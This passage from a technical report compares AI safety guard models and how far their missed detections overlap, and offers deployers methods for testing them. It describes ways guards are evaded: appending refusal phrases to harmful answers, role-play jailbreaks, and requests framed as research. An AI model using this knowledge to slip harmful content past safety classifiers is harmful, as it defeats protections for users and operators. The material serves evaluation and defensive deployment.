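| GuardReasoner 8B | Mostly WildGuardMix | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Sources undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
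| Qwen3Guard 8B | Sources undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 with added reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the unaltered harmful answers, but only 30% when it had to be right with every one of the three refusal phrases. The two Nemotron guards failed barely more often with refusal phrases than with other sentences. The guards ranked similarly in a second test on 394 harmful answers from Aegis 2.0, where WildGuard failed on 55%.

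Training data seems to matter more than the base model in making a guard vulnerable to refusal phrases. GuardReasoner 8B, Llama Guard 3 8B and Nemotron Safety Guard v2 all start from Llama 3.1 8B. Yet refusal phrases raised GuardReasoner's failure rate about 10 percentage points more than other sentences did, compared with only 2 points more for Llama Guard and less than 1 for Nemotron. WildGuard has a different base from GuardReasoner but shares much of its training data, and it had the largest gap of all. A deployer who chose WildGuard and GuardReasoner for their different makers and base models would have two guards with the same weakness.

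This still compares finished products that differ in many ways. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Llama Guard 3 8B doesn't. Size also matters, since in the three families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller model failed 6 to 7 points more often on average across all the test conditions. A firmer test would train one base model twice, once on the unbalanced data and once on a balanced version. Six of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, but their results favour NVIDIA's guards.

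Feng and colleagues suggest that Aegis 2.0 protected the Nemotron guards because it contains 5,200 safe answers that go beyond plain refusals. Google's Gemma 2 wrote them for NVIDIA, and they include warnings about consequences, offers of other help and changes of subject. Training on this variety would probably make a guard less likely to rely on one kind of wording. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the paper gives no count of harmful refusals in Aegis 2.0 to compare with the other two sets. NVIDIA also chose its labelling models for their agreement with WildGuard, but its guards didn't inherit WildGuard's weakness.

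The paper reports how often each guard failed, but not whether the guards failed on the same answers. The answers GuardReasoner 8B failed on could all be among those WildGuard failed on, or the two sets could barely overlap. So even this result doesn't show how strongly two guards' misses are correlated.

Feng and colleagues also found a way to repair the weakness without retraining. They collected examples in which a refusal phrase had changed a guard's verdict and used them to find the internal components (attention heads and neurons) most responsible for the change. They then permanently switched off those components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they considered, depending on the guard. The repair took a few hours on one graphics processor.

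The repair cut the average failure rate on the main test from 16.39% to 3.44% across the seven guards outside the Aegis group. Average F1 on unaltered answers barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%. The repair worked less well on GuardReasoner, which still failed on 11.7% of harmful answers at the 1B size and 8.5% at 8B. A deployer who runs an open guard could apply this repair, but a customer of a content-safety service would have to rely on the vendor.

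### Shared errors in general language models

Studies of general language models cover far more models than studies of guards do, and they can separate the effect of the maker from that of the base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

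Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how features of a model pair affect this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer added only 2 points. Their coefficients also imply that when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises by about 5 points on the larger leaderboard and 13 on the smaller one. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they had different developers and architectures.

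A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a lineage record could not have predicted this overlap.

These numbers can't be applied directly to guards. Two models can get a multiple-choice question wrong in different ways, but two guards that both miss a harmful message always give the same wrong label, "safe". Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same item, which is what matters for guards. Their findings still give a deployer reason to be wary of pairs with the same base model or developer. They also suggest that the two most accurate guards on the market may share more errors than a deployer would expect from guards with different developers.

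*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) is more directly about safety. The researchers sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Another model judged whether each answer complied with a malicious request, and the researchers checked its labels against those of two people. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts. All seven models gave harmful answers to only 18 prompts, while all three Gemma models, and no model from another family, gave harmful answers to 43.

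The Gemma models gave harmful answers to 5% to 6% of the prompts. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed together on about one prompt in the set. Even if every failure fell on the 53% of prompts labelled malicious, the expected number would be about four. Some of the excess must occur because some malicious requests are harder to refuse than others. The Gemma models also failed more than twice as often as the other families, which makes failures by Gemma alone more likely. Mishra and colleagues attribute the clustering to shared training data and methods, but they didn't test this.

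The general models in this study also fail in a different way from guards, by helping with a harmful request rather than by not recognising one. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2 but trained further to classify text, and the study doesn't show that it misses the prompts that Gemma models answer harmfully. Still, the clustering is a reason to test whether two guards with the same base model miss the same prompts before paying for both.

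### Different ancestors, same errors

Guards with the same base can still perform quite differently. *TRACE* found that YuFeng-XGuard 8B consistently outscored Qwen3Guard 8B on answers and on written reasoning, although both start from the same Qwen3 model. *TRACE* attributes this to YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set, 2.80 million examples compared with 1.19 million, though the data may also differ in content. Ghosh and colleagues likewise trained a guard from Llama 3.1 that outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, which has the same base. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that general models can fail on different prompts even when their training is the same.

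When safeguards fail together, a shared base model may not be the reason. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied several defences around one language model and found that 71% of the association between their failures came from differences in how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the undefended model. The rest was no larger than they would expect from the attack's consistency between runs. They had expected the shared model to explain the association, and they couldn't rule out that it had some effect, because that would require changing the model while keeping the defences the same.

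For a deployer, the more dangerous mistake is to assume that guards with separate lineages fail independently. WildGuard and ShieldGemma have different makers, base models and labellers, and their main documented overlap is some of Anthropic's prompts. Yet *LongGuard* (2026), which tested 15 guards on very long texts, puts both in the group whose performance collapses completely. Google trained ShieldGemma on inputs of at most about 8,000 tokens, so much longer texts would be unfamiliar to it, and WildGuard may have a similar limitation. A deployer who paired the two for their separate origins could discover this shared weakness only by testing both on long documents.

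## Comparing which harms each product is built to detect

Two guards can miss the same message because neither guard's taxonomy includes that kind of harm. This is a coverage gap, and each guard labels the message "safe" as its maker intended. A detection error is a miss on a harm that the taxonomy does include. A more accurate guard, or one with a different lineage, may correct detection errors, but to close a coverage gap, the deployer needs a guard with a different taxonomy or a safeguard of its own.

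### Why accurate guards can share a gap

Suppose that 20% of the harmful messages a deployer receives fall outside the taxonomies of both its guards, and that each guard independently misses 10% of the rest. Each guard then misses 28% of all harmful messages. Both miss 20.8%, which is the uncovered 20% plus 1% of the rest. If their overall misses were independent, both would miss only about 8%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.64, even though their errors on the covered messages are independent. Adding a third or fourth guard with the same taxonomy would bring the joint miss rate closer to 20%, but never below it.

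Published miss rates often don't show this problem, because makers tend to test a guard on the categories they trained it to detect, as Meta did with Llama Guard 4.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found a large coverage gap while studying attacks on toxicity classifiers. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in Jigsaw, a collection of comments from Wikipedia. Its eleven categories include hate but not ordinary rudeness, such as telling someone that their observations are "consistent with those of most imbeciles". On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the same guard labelled 69% of items correctly. The 69% also counts harmless items, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to be explained by that alone. A second guard with the same eleven categories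 would probably have missed most of the same insults.

More general evidence comes from Hu's July 2026 benchmark paper, *Safety-Flag*, which ran four guards on the same items from six public safety tests. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items, Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, Aegis 17% and WildGuard 11%. Hu concludes that several guards miss more outside their documented coverage. Hu's example is ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm and which missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, a test with fourteen categories.

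Coverage probably explains only part of these differences. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 also had the fewest false alarms (4% and 5%, compared with 13% for WildGuard and 19% for Aegis), so they may have a higher threshold for labeling anything unsafe. WildGuard and Aegis had each been trained on data that overlapped with one of the tests, which gave them an advantage. A better test of coverage would count misses separately for harms inside and outside each guard's taxonomy.

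### Where the lists come from

Several guards take their harm categories from the same source. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, listed 13 hazards for general chatbots. The first Llama Guard had its own list, but Llama Guard 3 adopted the MLCommons list, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Llama Guard 4's 14 categories appear to be those 13 plus code interpreter abuse.

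NVIDIA built Aegis on the first Llama Guard and also started from its list of harms, adding broad classes such as illegal activity, immoral activity and economic harm. NVIDIA's current Nemotron guard has a longer list, with 23 categories.

ShieldGemma's list is shorter, and sources describe it differently. Hu counts four types of harm, while Gehrmann and colleagues name six: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and profanity. Although their list includes profanity, they had to add inappropriate language to the model's instructions when they ran it because it had no such category. Deployers should take the list from the documentation for the exact version they plan to run.

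Qwen3Guard has nine categories, which OVHcloud's *Safety first*, a guide from a French cloud company that hosts the guard, sets out with definitions:

- violence
- nonviolent illegal acts
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks (attempts to override the assistant's instructions)

The "politically sensitive topics" category covers only deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public, not political discussion in general. OVHcloud still warns that a Chinese company's idea of toxic content may differ from the customer's, and notes that customers can ignore categories they don't want. The guard returns only one category per message, so a violent jailbreak may be labelled as either violence or a jailbreak.

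The guide also shows why deployers should read the maker's own definitions. Its entry for personal information covers details shared "with authorisation", presumably a mistake for "without".

### How coverage varies by field

*POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark from June 2025, takes its harms from published rules instead of a guard maker's list. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social media, finance and law. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules, then had language models with weak safety training write messages that broke each rule. For each harmful message, they also generated a harmless one on the same topic. They ran 19 guards on the resulting set of more than 100,000 items.

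The table gives the share of harmful items that seven of the guards caught. The social media column covers online communities such as Reddit, and the workplace column covers conduct rules from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA.

| Guard | Social media | Workplace | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87% | 89% | 86% | 74% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 72% | 77% | 64% | 86% |
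| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 24% | 61% | 66% | 76% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 50% | 43% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29% | 24% | 1% | 2% | 52% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 14% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

A deployer in finance would gain almost nothing by adding ShieldGemma or Azure's service to another guard, at least in the configurations tested. Azure's service also caught little on social media, so a lenient threshold may have contributed to its low scores.

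Some of the higher figures are misleading too. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the harmful law items, but if half the items are harmful, as the benchmark's design implies, the published scores mean that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. It therefore did no better than chance on law. Granite Guardian caught 86% of the harmful finance items and flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones.

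Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Llama Guard on 23 categories from Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 0.294 for version 1 to 0.605 for version 4, with the largest gain on misinformation (0.045 to 0.692). But on hate speech, which guardrail models have long covered, F1 fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. They conclude that a product line can get worse at detecting common harms as its coverage broadens.

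A drop of 0.043 in one category is weak support for a general rule, but their results outside social media include a much larger drop. On items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations, version 3 (at 8 billion parameters) caught 25% and version 4 caught 3%. Llama Guard 3 and 4 do have a privacy category, but it may not include the many GDPR duties that concern how organisations handle data. Whatever the cause, a deployer can't assume that a newer version still catches everything the older one caught.

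### How to compare categories

A deployer can make the comparison in a spreadsheet, with one row for each harm and one column for each product.

1. Write down the harms that matter in this deployment, with an example of each. Compliance and customer service staff will know of harms that engineers don't. The list depends on the business as well as the industry: investment advice is a problem for a software vendor's assistant but may be the whole purpose of a wealth manager's.
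2. Find the closest category in each product's documentation and read its definition. Mark the harm as covered, partly covered or absent. If the vendor publishes no usable definition, mark it as unknown. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, did the same when they mapped the coverage of public test sets.
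3. Send each product about ten harmful items for every row marked covered or partly covered, along with some harmless items on the same topic.
4. Look for rows that no product covers. Adding another of these products won't help with them.

Ten items are enough to reveal a badly mismatched definition, though too few to estimate a miss rate. A guard that catches 90% of the cases of a harm would miss five or more of ten unrelated items in only about one of every 600 such tests.

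The test in step 3 matters because two categories with the same name can have different definitions. MLCommons' category for specialised advice includes financial advice, but its benchmark accepts such advice if the answer carries a disclaimer. A bank may have to block the advice even with a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues define personal information broadly enough to include a person's religion or political affiliation. Llama Guard 3, which has a privacy category, caught only 41% of their prompts on personal information.

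### An example: a bank's assistant

A retail bank building an assistant to answer customers' questions about accounts and payments can take part of its list of harms from a taxonomy by Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at Bloomberg. They wrote it for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, and note that banks may need other categories. They tested it on 10,400 prompts that staff had written while trying to make financial assistants misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the prompts, and the majority label counted.

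The table shows how the bank might fill in its spreadsheet for three guards. The percentages are the shares of harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B each flagged in the Bloomberg test, which didn't include Qwen3Guard.

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to buy or sell an investment | Partly (specialised advice), 32% | Absent, 0% | Absent |
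| Someone's personal details | Covered (privacy), 41% | Absent, 0% | Covered (personal information) |
| Confidential business information | Absent, 14% | Absent, 1% | Absent |
| Market abuse and bribery | Partly (crime), 37% | Absent, 16% | Partly (nonviolent illegal acts) |
| Offensive language | Absent, 15% | Partly (harassment), 30% | Covered (unethical acts) |
| Questions unrelated to finance | Absent, 11% | Absent, 7% | Absent |
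| A wrong fee or interest rate | Absent, not tested | Absent, not tested | Absent |

None of the three lists covers confidential information, unrelated questions or wrong fees. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of the confidential information prompts and ShieldGemma flagged 1%, so together they caught at most 15%, whichever prompts each one caught. The test also included the first Llama Guard and Aegis, which flagged 1% and 4%, so all four guards together would have missed at least 80% of these prompts. For investment advice, the four would have missed at least 62%.

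The guards also did poorly on harms their makers do list. Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg grouped violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and similar topics under "social media headline risk". Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.34 on this category, compared with the 0.94 its makers report on their own tests. ShieldGemma scored 0.55 compared with 0.83, and Aegis 0.58 compared with 0.76. Neither version of Llama Guard flagged a question about where to buy a gun at a mall for self-defence, though the other guards did. Part of the drop must come from the category's breadth, since its examples include asking which of two people would win a cage match. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions vary but think this explains only a minority of the drop.

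The bank might try to fill the gaps by adding its own categories to a guard's instructions. The Bloomberg team tried this with all four guards. ShieldGemma's detection of investment advice rose from 0% to 73%, but it also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions, up from none. Llama Guard 3 caught about as much as before overall, but its false alarm rate on the ordinary questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The team suggests that training had tied the guards to their original categories. Guards designed to follow a deployer's written rules may handle added categories better.

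Some of the bank's gaps don't need a guard. An assistant that has no access to confidential files can't disclose them, and software can check a quoted fee against the bank's price list. Gehrmann and colleagues also recommend limiting data access as one alternative to changing the underlying model.

A good score on someone else's finance test also doesn't show that a guard meets the bank's needs. Granite Guardian did well on finance in *POLY-GUARD*, where the harms are mostly crimes and deceptions such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. General guards often have categories for crime. But a Bloomberg test question about a popular stock fund, "Should I buy SPY today?", involves no crime, and almost every guard setup let it through.

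### The case for and against a shared taxonomy

If every vendor used MLCommons' list, deployers could compare guards much more easily. For example, they could see which product missed more privacy violations without first working out what each vendor meant by privacy. An auditor could check a vendor's claims against a public definition, and one labelled test set would work for every product. Without a common list, the Bloomberg team had to match each guard's categories to its own by hand, and other researchers might have matched them differently.

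The drawback is that every product would leave out the same harms, and tests built from the same list wouldn't reveal the omission. Public test sets already have such gaps. Machlovi and colleagues find that they concentrate on overt toxicity and contain too little on subtle bias, leaks of private data, and medical, legal or financial advice. A pair of guards could do very well on such tests and still miss harms to the bank's customers.

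But separate lists don't necessarily solve this. The guards in the Bloomberg test had four different taxonomies, none of which covered confidential business information. Their makers were all writing for a general audience, so they tended to think of the same harms. The 19 guards in *POLY-GUARD* also have varied taxonomies, but their average F1 on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

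A shared taxonomy is useful for comparing products, as long as the deployer uses its own list to decide which harms the products need to catch. Qwen3Guard's category for offensive language might justify using it alongside Llama Guard 3 at the bank, if it passes the ten-item test. For harms that both guards already cover, such as personal details, comparing categories can't show whether the second guard would catch what the first misses.

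## Measuring whether two guards miss the same inputs

A deployer can find out whether a second guard catches what the first one misses by running both on the same harmful items and counting the items both miss. Most of the work is collecting and labelling the items, and mistakes in either step can make two guards look much more independent than they are.

### The test, step by step

1. Collect fresh items. The best source is the deployer's own traffic from after both guards came out, because neither maker can have trained on it. About 500 harmful items and 1,000 harmless ones are enough for a useful first result.
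2. Label the items without using any candidate guard. At least two people should apply the deployer's own rules, without seeing any guard's verdict.
3. Set every guard to the same false-alarm rate. Run the harmless items through each guard and adjust its threshold until it flags the same share of them, such as 2%.
4. Run all the guards on the same harmful items.
5. For each pair, count four outcomes: both guards catch the item, only A misses it, only B misses it, or both miss it.

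Harmful messages are rare in most traffic. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample needs about 50,000 messages to include 500 harmful ones. User complaints, keyword searches and a model other than the candidate guards can help find them faster, and staff can write more examples. Each method favours certain kinds of harm, so using several helps.

Deliberate attacks shouldn't dominate the test set. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations in which real chatbots embarrassed or harmed the companies running them. They attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse. Publicly reported incidents aren't a random sample of failures, but a deployer's own complaints file may look similar. They also wrote a safe version of each conversation by changing only the chatbot's replies, then ran ten moderation systems on both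 sets, which is a good way to test how guards judge answers. But 68 incidents are too few to measure overlap, since a guard that misses 20% of them has only about 14 misses to compare.

Harmless items should resemble the harmful ones in style, so that a guard can't use style to tell them apart. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for answers, reports an early training set in which one generator wrote the harmful answers and another wrote their harmless counterparts. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, apparently because the guard could recognise each generator's style.

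Benchmark labels also need checking, because items with wrong labels tend to show up as shared misses. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged 66.6% to be genuine. They attributed the rest to wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy. The developers had an interest in excusing their own guard, but even half that share of bad labels would matter.

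Harmless text from other sources is a poor substitute for a deployer's real traffic when measuring a guard's false-alarm rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions and found that the rate differed on other harmless prompts. A deployer can't adjust a guard that returns only a verdict, but can tune the other guards to match its false-alarm rate.

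### Reading the four counts

Suppose guard A misses 100 of 500 harmful items, guard B misses 150, and both miss the same 76. These numbers match the earlier pair of guards with a miss correlation of 0.5.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 326 | 74 | 400 |
| A misses | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

A and B both miss 76 of the 500 items, a joint miss rate of 15.2%. B misses 76% of the items that A misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 83%. If the misses were independent, that share would be near 30%, so chance can't explain the overlap.

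The width of that interval depends on how many items A misses, not on the size of the whole set. If A missed only 25 of the 500 items and B missed 19 of those, the share would still be 76%, but the interval would run from about 57% to 89%. A deployer with a stronger first guard therefore needs more harmful items to estimate the share with the same precision.

The same table shows why the deployer mustn't use the candidate guards to select the test items. Suppose the deployer labels only messages that at least one guard flagged. The 76 harmful items that both guards missed would never be labelled. A would then appear to miss 24 of 424 harmful items and B 74, with no overlap. The miss correlation would be about −0.11, so two guards with heavily overlapping misses would appear to do slightly better than independent ones.

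Adding B to A catches 24 more harmful items, but a fair comparison lowers A's threshold until A alone flags as many harmless items as the pair. If each guard flags 20 of the 1,000 harmless items and both flag 8 of the same ones, the pair flags 32. If A alone misses 80 harmful items with its threshold lowered to flag 32 harmless ones, and the pair misses 76, adding B catches only 4 more of the 500 harmful items.

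Deployers shouldn't choose a pair of guards for its low miss correlation, because a pair with a higher correlation can let fewer harmful items through. Two guards that independently miss 40% and 50% of harmful items have a correlation of zero and together let 20% through. Two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, let through only 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite older research by Kuncheva and Whitaker on combining classifiers, which found that such measures track a combination's accuracy imperfectly. Deployers should compare joint miss rates at equal false-alarm rates and use the correlation to understand them.

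Ghanem recommends calculating overlap separately for each type of failure, with confidence intervals, because two systems can be independent on one type and correlated on another. For guards, that means separate counts for self-harm, fraud and other categories. With 500 items, only the largest categories will have enough misses for a useful estimate.

### What separate scores can't settle

Two guards' published miss rates set limits on their joint miss rate. It can't be higher than the lower of the two rates, or lower than their sum minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative). The table applies these limits to miss rates from Harsh and colleagues' benchmark of 14 guards and 79,331 prompts.

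| Pair and type of item | Separate miss rates | Lowest possible joint rate | If independent | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard and Nemotron, threats | 27.4%, 38.8% | 0% | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3Guard and Nemotron, profanity | 23.8%, 15.1% | 0% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, threats | 79.5%, 65.7% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, profanity | 87.9%, 85.6% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

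Based on the published rates, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron might together catch every threat, or Nemotron might catch nothing that Qwen3Guard misses. Published rates are more useful for ruling out a weak pair. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, for example, would together miss at least 45% of these threats, however different their errors were. Harsh and colleagues ran every guard on the same prompts, so they could have counted joint misses, but the paper reports each guard separately.

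One part of the benchmark does settle the question. On 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of forbidden requests, Qwen3Guard missed 45%. Nemotron, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and another guard, MD-Judge, missed none. Any of those four would have caught everything that Qwen3Guard missed. But any of them would also have done just as well without Qwen3Guard, so for a deployer facing only such requests, the answer would be to switch guards rather than combine them. (A guard with no misses in 154 items could still have a true miss rate of about 2%.)

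The automatic toxicity scores limit what we can conclude from the rest of the benchmark. The labels for 67,521 of the 79,331 prompts are based on scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, Qwen3Guard's miss rate fell from 16% to 8% and Nemotron's from 23% to 13%, although the guards' verdicts did not change. Many of the apparent misses were therefore prompts that scored near the cut-off, so some shared misses may not be real.

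### Why unrelated guards miss the same items

As the earlier example of blunt and disguised items showed, misses overlap when the same items are hard for both guards. Ghanem restates the 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee behind this argument. Write a(x) for the chance that a guard built like A misses item x, and b(x) for the chance that one built like B does. Suppose that nothing else connects the two guards' errors. Then:

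joint miss rate = average of a(x)·b(x) = p₁·p₂ + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two guards' miss rates, the averages of a(x) and b(x). The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, which would be ideal in a second guard. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible when developers deliberately use different methods.

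On the benchmark, Qwen3Guard missed 1.9% of violent items and 27.4% of threats, while Nemotron missed 4.4% and 38.8%. If a test had equal numbers of each, and the guards' misses were independent within each category, both guards would miss 5.4% of items. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict 3.2%. The difference corresponds to a miss correlation of about 0.15, which arises entirely because threats are harder to catch than violent items. Items also vary in difficulty within a category, which would add to the correlation.

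In Knight and Leveson's software experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one missile-launch specification, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed a screening of 200 tests. In the million-input test, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different agents shared failures, many of which Ron and colleagues traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

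A guard's harm policy is its specification. If most policies are vague about, for example, a detailed historical account of a poisoning, guards from unrelated vendors may all let it through.

Running several programs still helped, even though their failures were correlated. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. The individual programs rarely failed, so the improvement may not carry over to guards that miss a fifth of harmful items.

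The cause of an overlap affects what to try next. The deployer in the worked example could read the 76 shared misses and run a third guard, with a different lineage, on them. If it also misses most of them, they are probably hard for guards in general, and the deployer may do better with a different kind of safeguard. If it catches most of them, A and B probably share a weakness, and either one would work better paired with the third guard than with the other.

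### Ten guards on the same prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which present a harmful request as research or business. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Every guard in Young's comparison of the two sets did worse on the new prompts.

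Accuracy is misleading here because harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 prompts in the public set but only 10 of the 145 in the new set. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would be much lower on the new set even if it detected harmful prompts equally well in both. Young's overall figures allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The table gives ranges because the paper doesn't report how each guard did on the 10 harmless prompts in the new set.

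| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
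| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, because the guard caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, Granite Guardian 3.3 and Nemotron are real. A deployer choosing among these guards by their public scores would pick Qwen3Guard, but Granite Guardian 3.3 caught more of the new harmful prompts.

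Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompt set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 percentage points is far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. More concerning, the same person wrote the new prompts and tested the guards. Some of the published examples labelled harmful look harmless or fall outside the harm categories most guards use, so guards that let them through may be working as their makers intended.

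Young also had to use fixed rules to convert each guard's output into a verdict, and some outputs weren't verdicts. Nemotron answered the user instead of classifying the prompt in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. According to the text, this Granite model let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, but the results table implies that it failed on about half. Outputs that the rules couldn't interpret would explain much of the difference if the table counts them as errors and the text doesn't. In a deployer's own test, an unreadable output should count as a catch if the live system would block the message and as a miss if it wouldn't.

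A guard's instructions can matter as much as the choice of guard. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. A fair comparison runs each guard exactly as it will run in production.

A fifth of the prompts (291) defeated at least seven of the ten guards. Given the guards' accuracy, independent errors would have produced only about 140 such prompts. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or requests framed as research. Differences in prompt difficulty probably explain part of the excess, and shared lineage may explain some of the rest, since the ten guards included three versions of Llama Guard, two of ShieldGemma and two of Granite Guardian. Unreadable outputs could also have added to the count.

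Young doesn't report how many prompts each pair of guards missed together. The paper compares pairs with McNemar's test, but that test uses only the items that one guard got right and the other got wrong. In the worked example, it would compare 24 with 74 and show that A is the better guard. The 76 items that both missed would not affect the result.

### Why agreement isn't the same as shared misses

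Some studies report how often guards agree, which is easier to measure because no one has to label the items. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three guards to judge five language models' answers to harmful questions, with and without documents for the models to consult. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

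Kappa counts every item on which two guards agree, including harmless ones that both correctly pass, so these figures don't establish that ShieldGemma would be the better partner for either guard. If the earlier guards, which miss 100 and 150 of 500 harmful items, miss them independently, both miss 30. Suppose the test also has 500 harmless items, of which each guard flags 10, including 4 that both flag. Kappa for the whole set is then about 0.57, in the middle of the range that Indira Saravanan and Fraser found, although the miss correlation is zero. If the guards share 76 misses instead, kappa rises to about 0.77. If the harmless items are then removed, kappa falls to about 0.48, although the misses are the same.

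Low agreement can also come from a coverage gap. ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of answers about fraud, compared with 15% for Llama Guard and 16% for WildGuard. On chemical weapons, it flagged 33%, compared with 16% and 19%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had no human labels for harm, so some of ShieldGemma's extra flags on weapons may be false alarms. They also read some of the answers and found ones that the guards hadn't flagged but probably should have. When two guards both miss an answer, they agree on it, which raises kappa. A deployer who treats high agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore overlook these cases.

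### Combined guards compared with the best single guard

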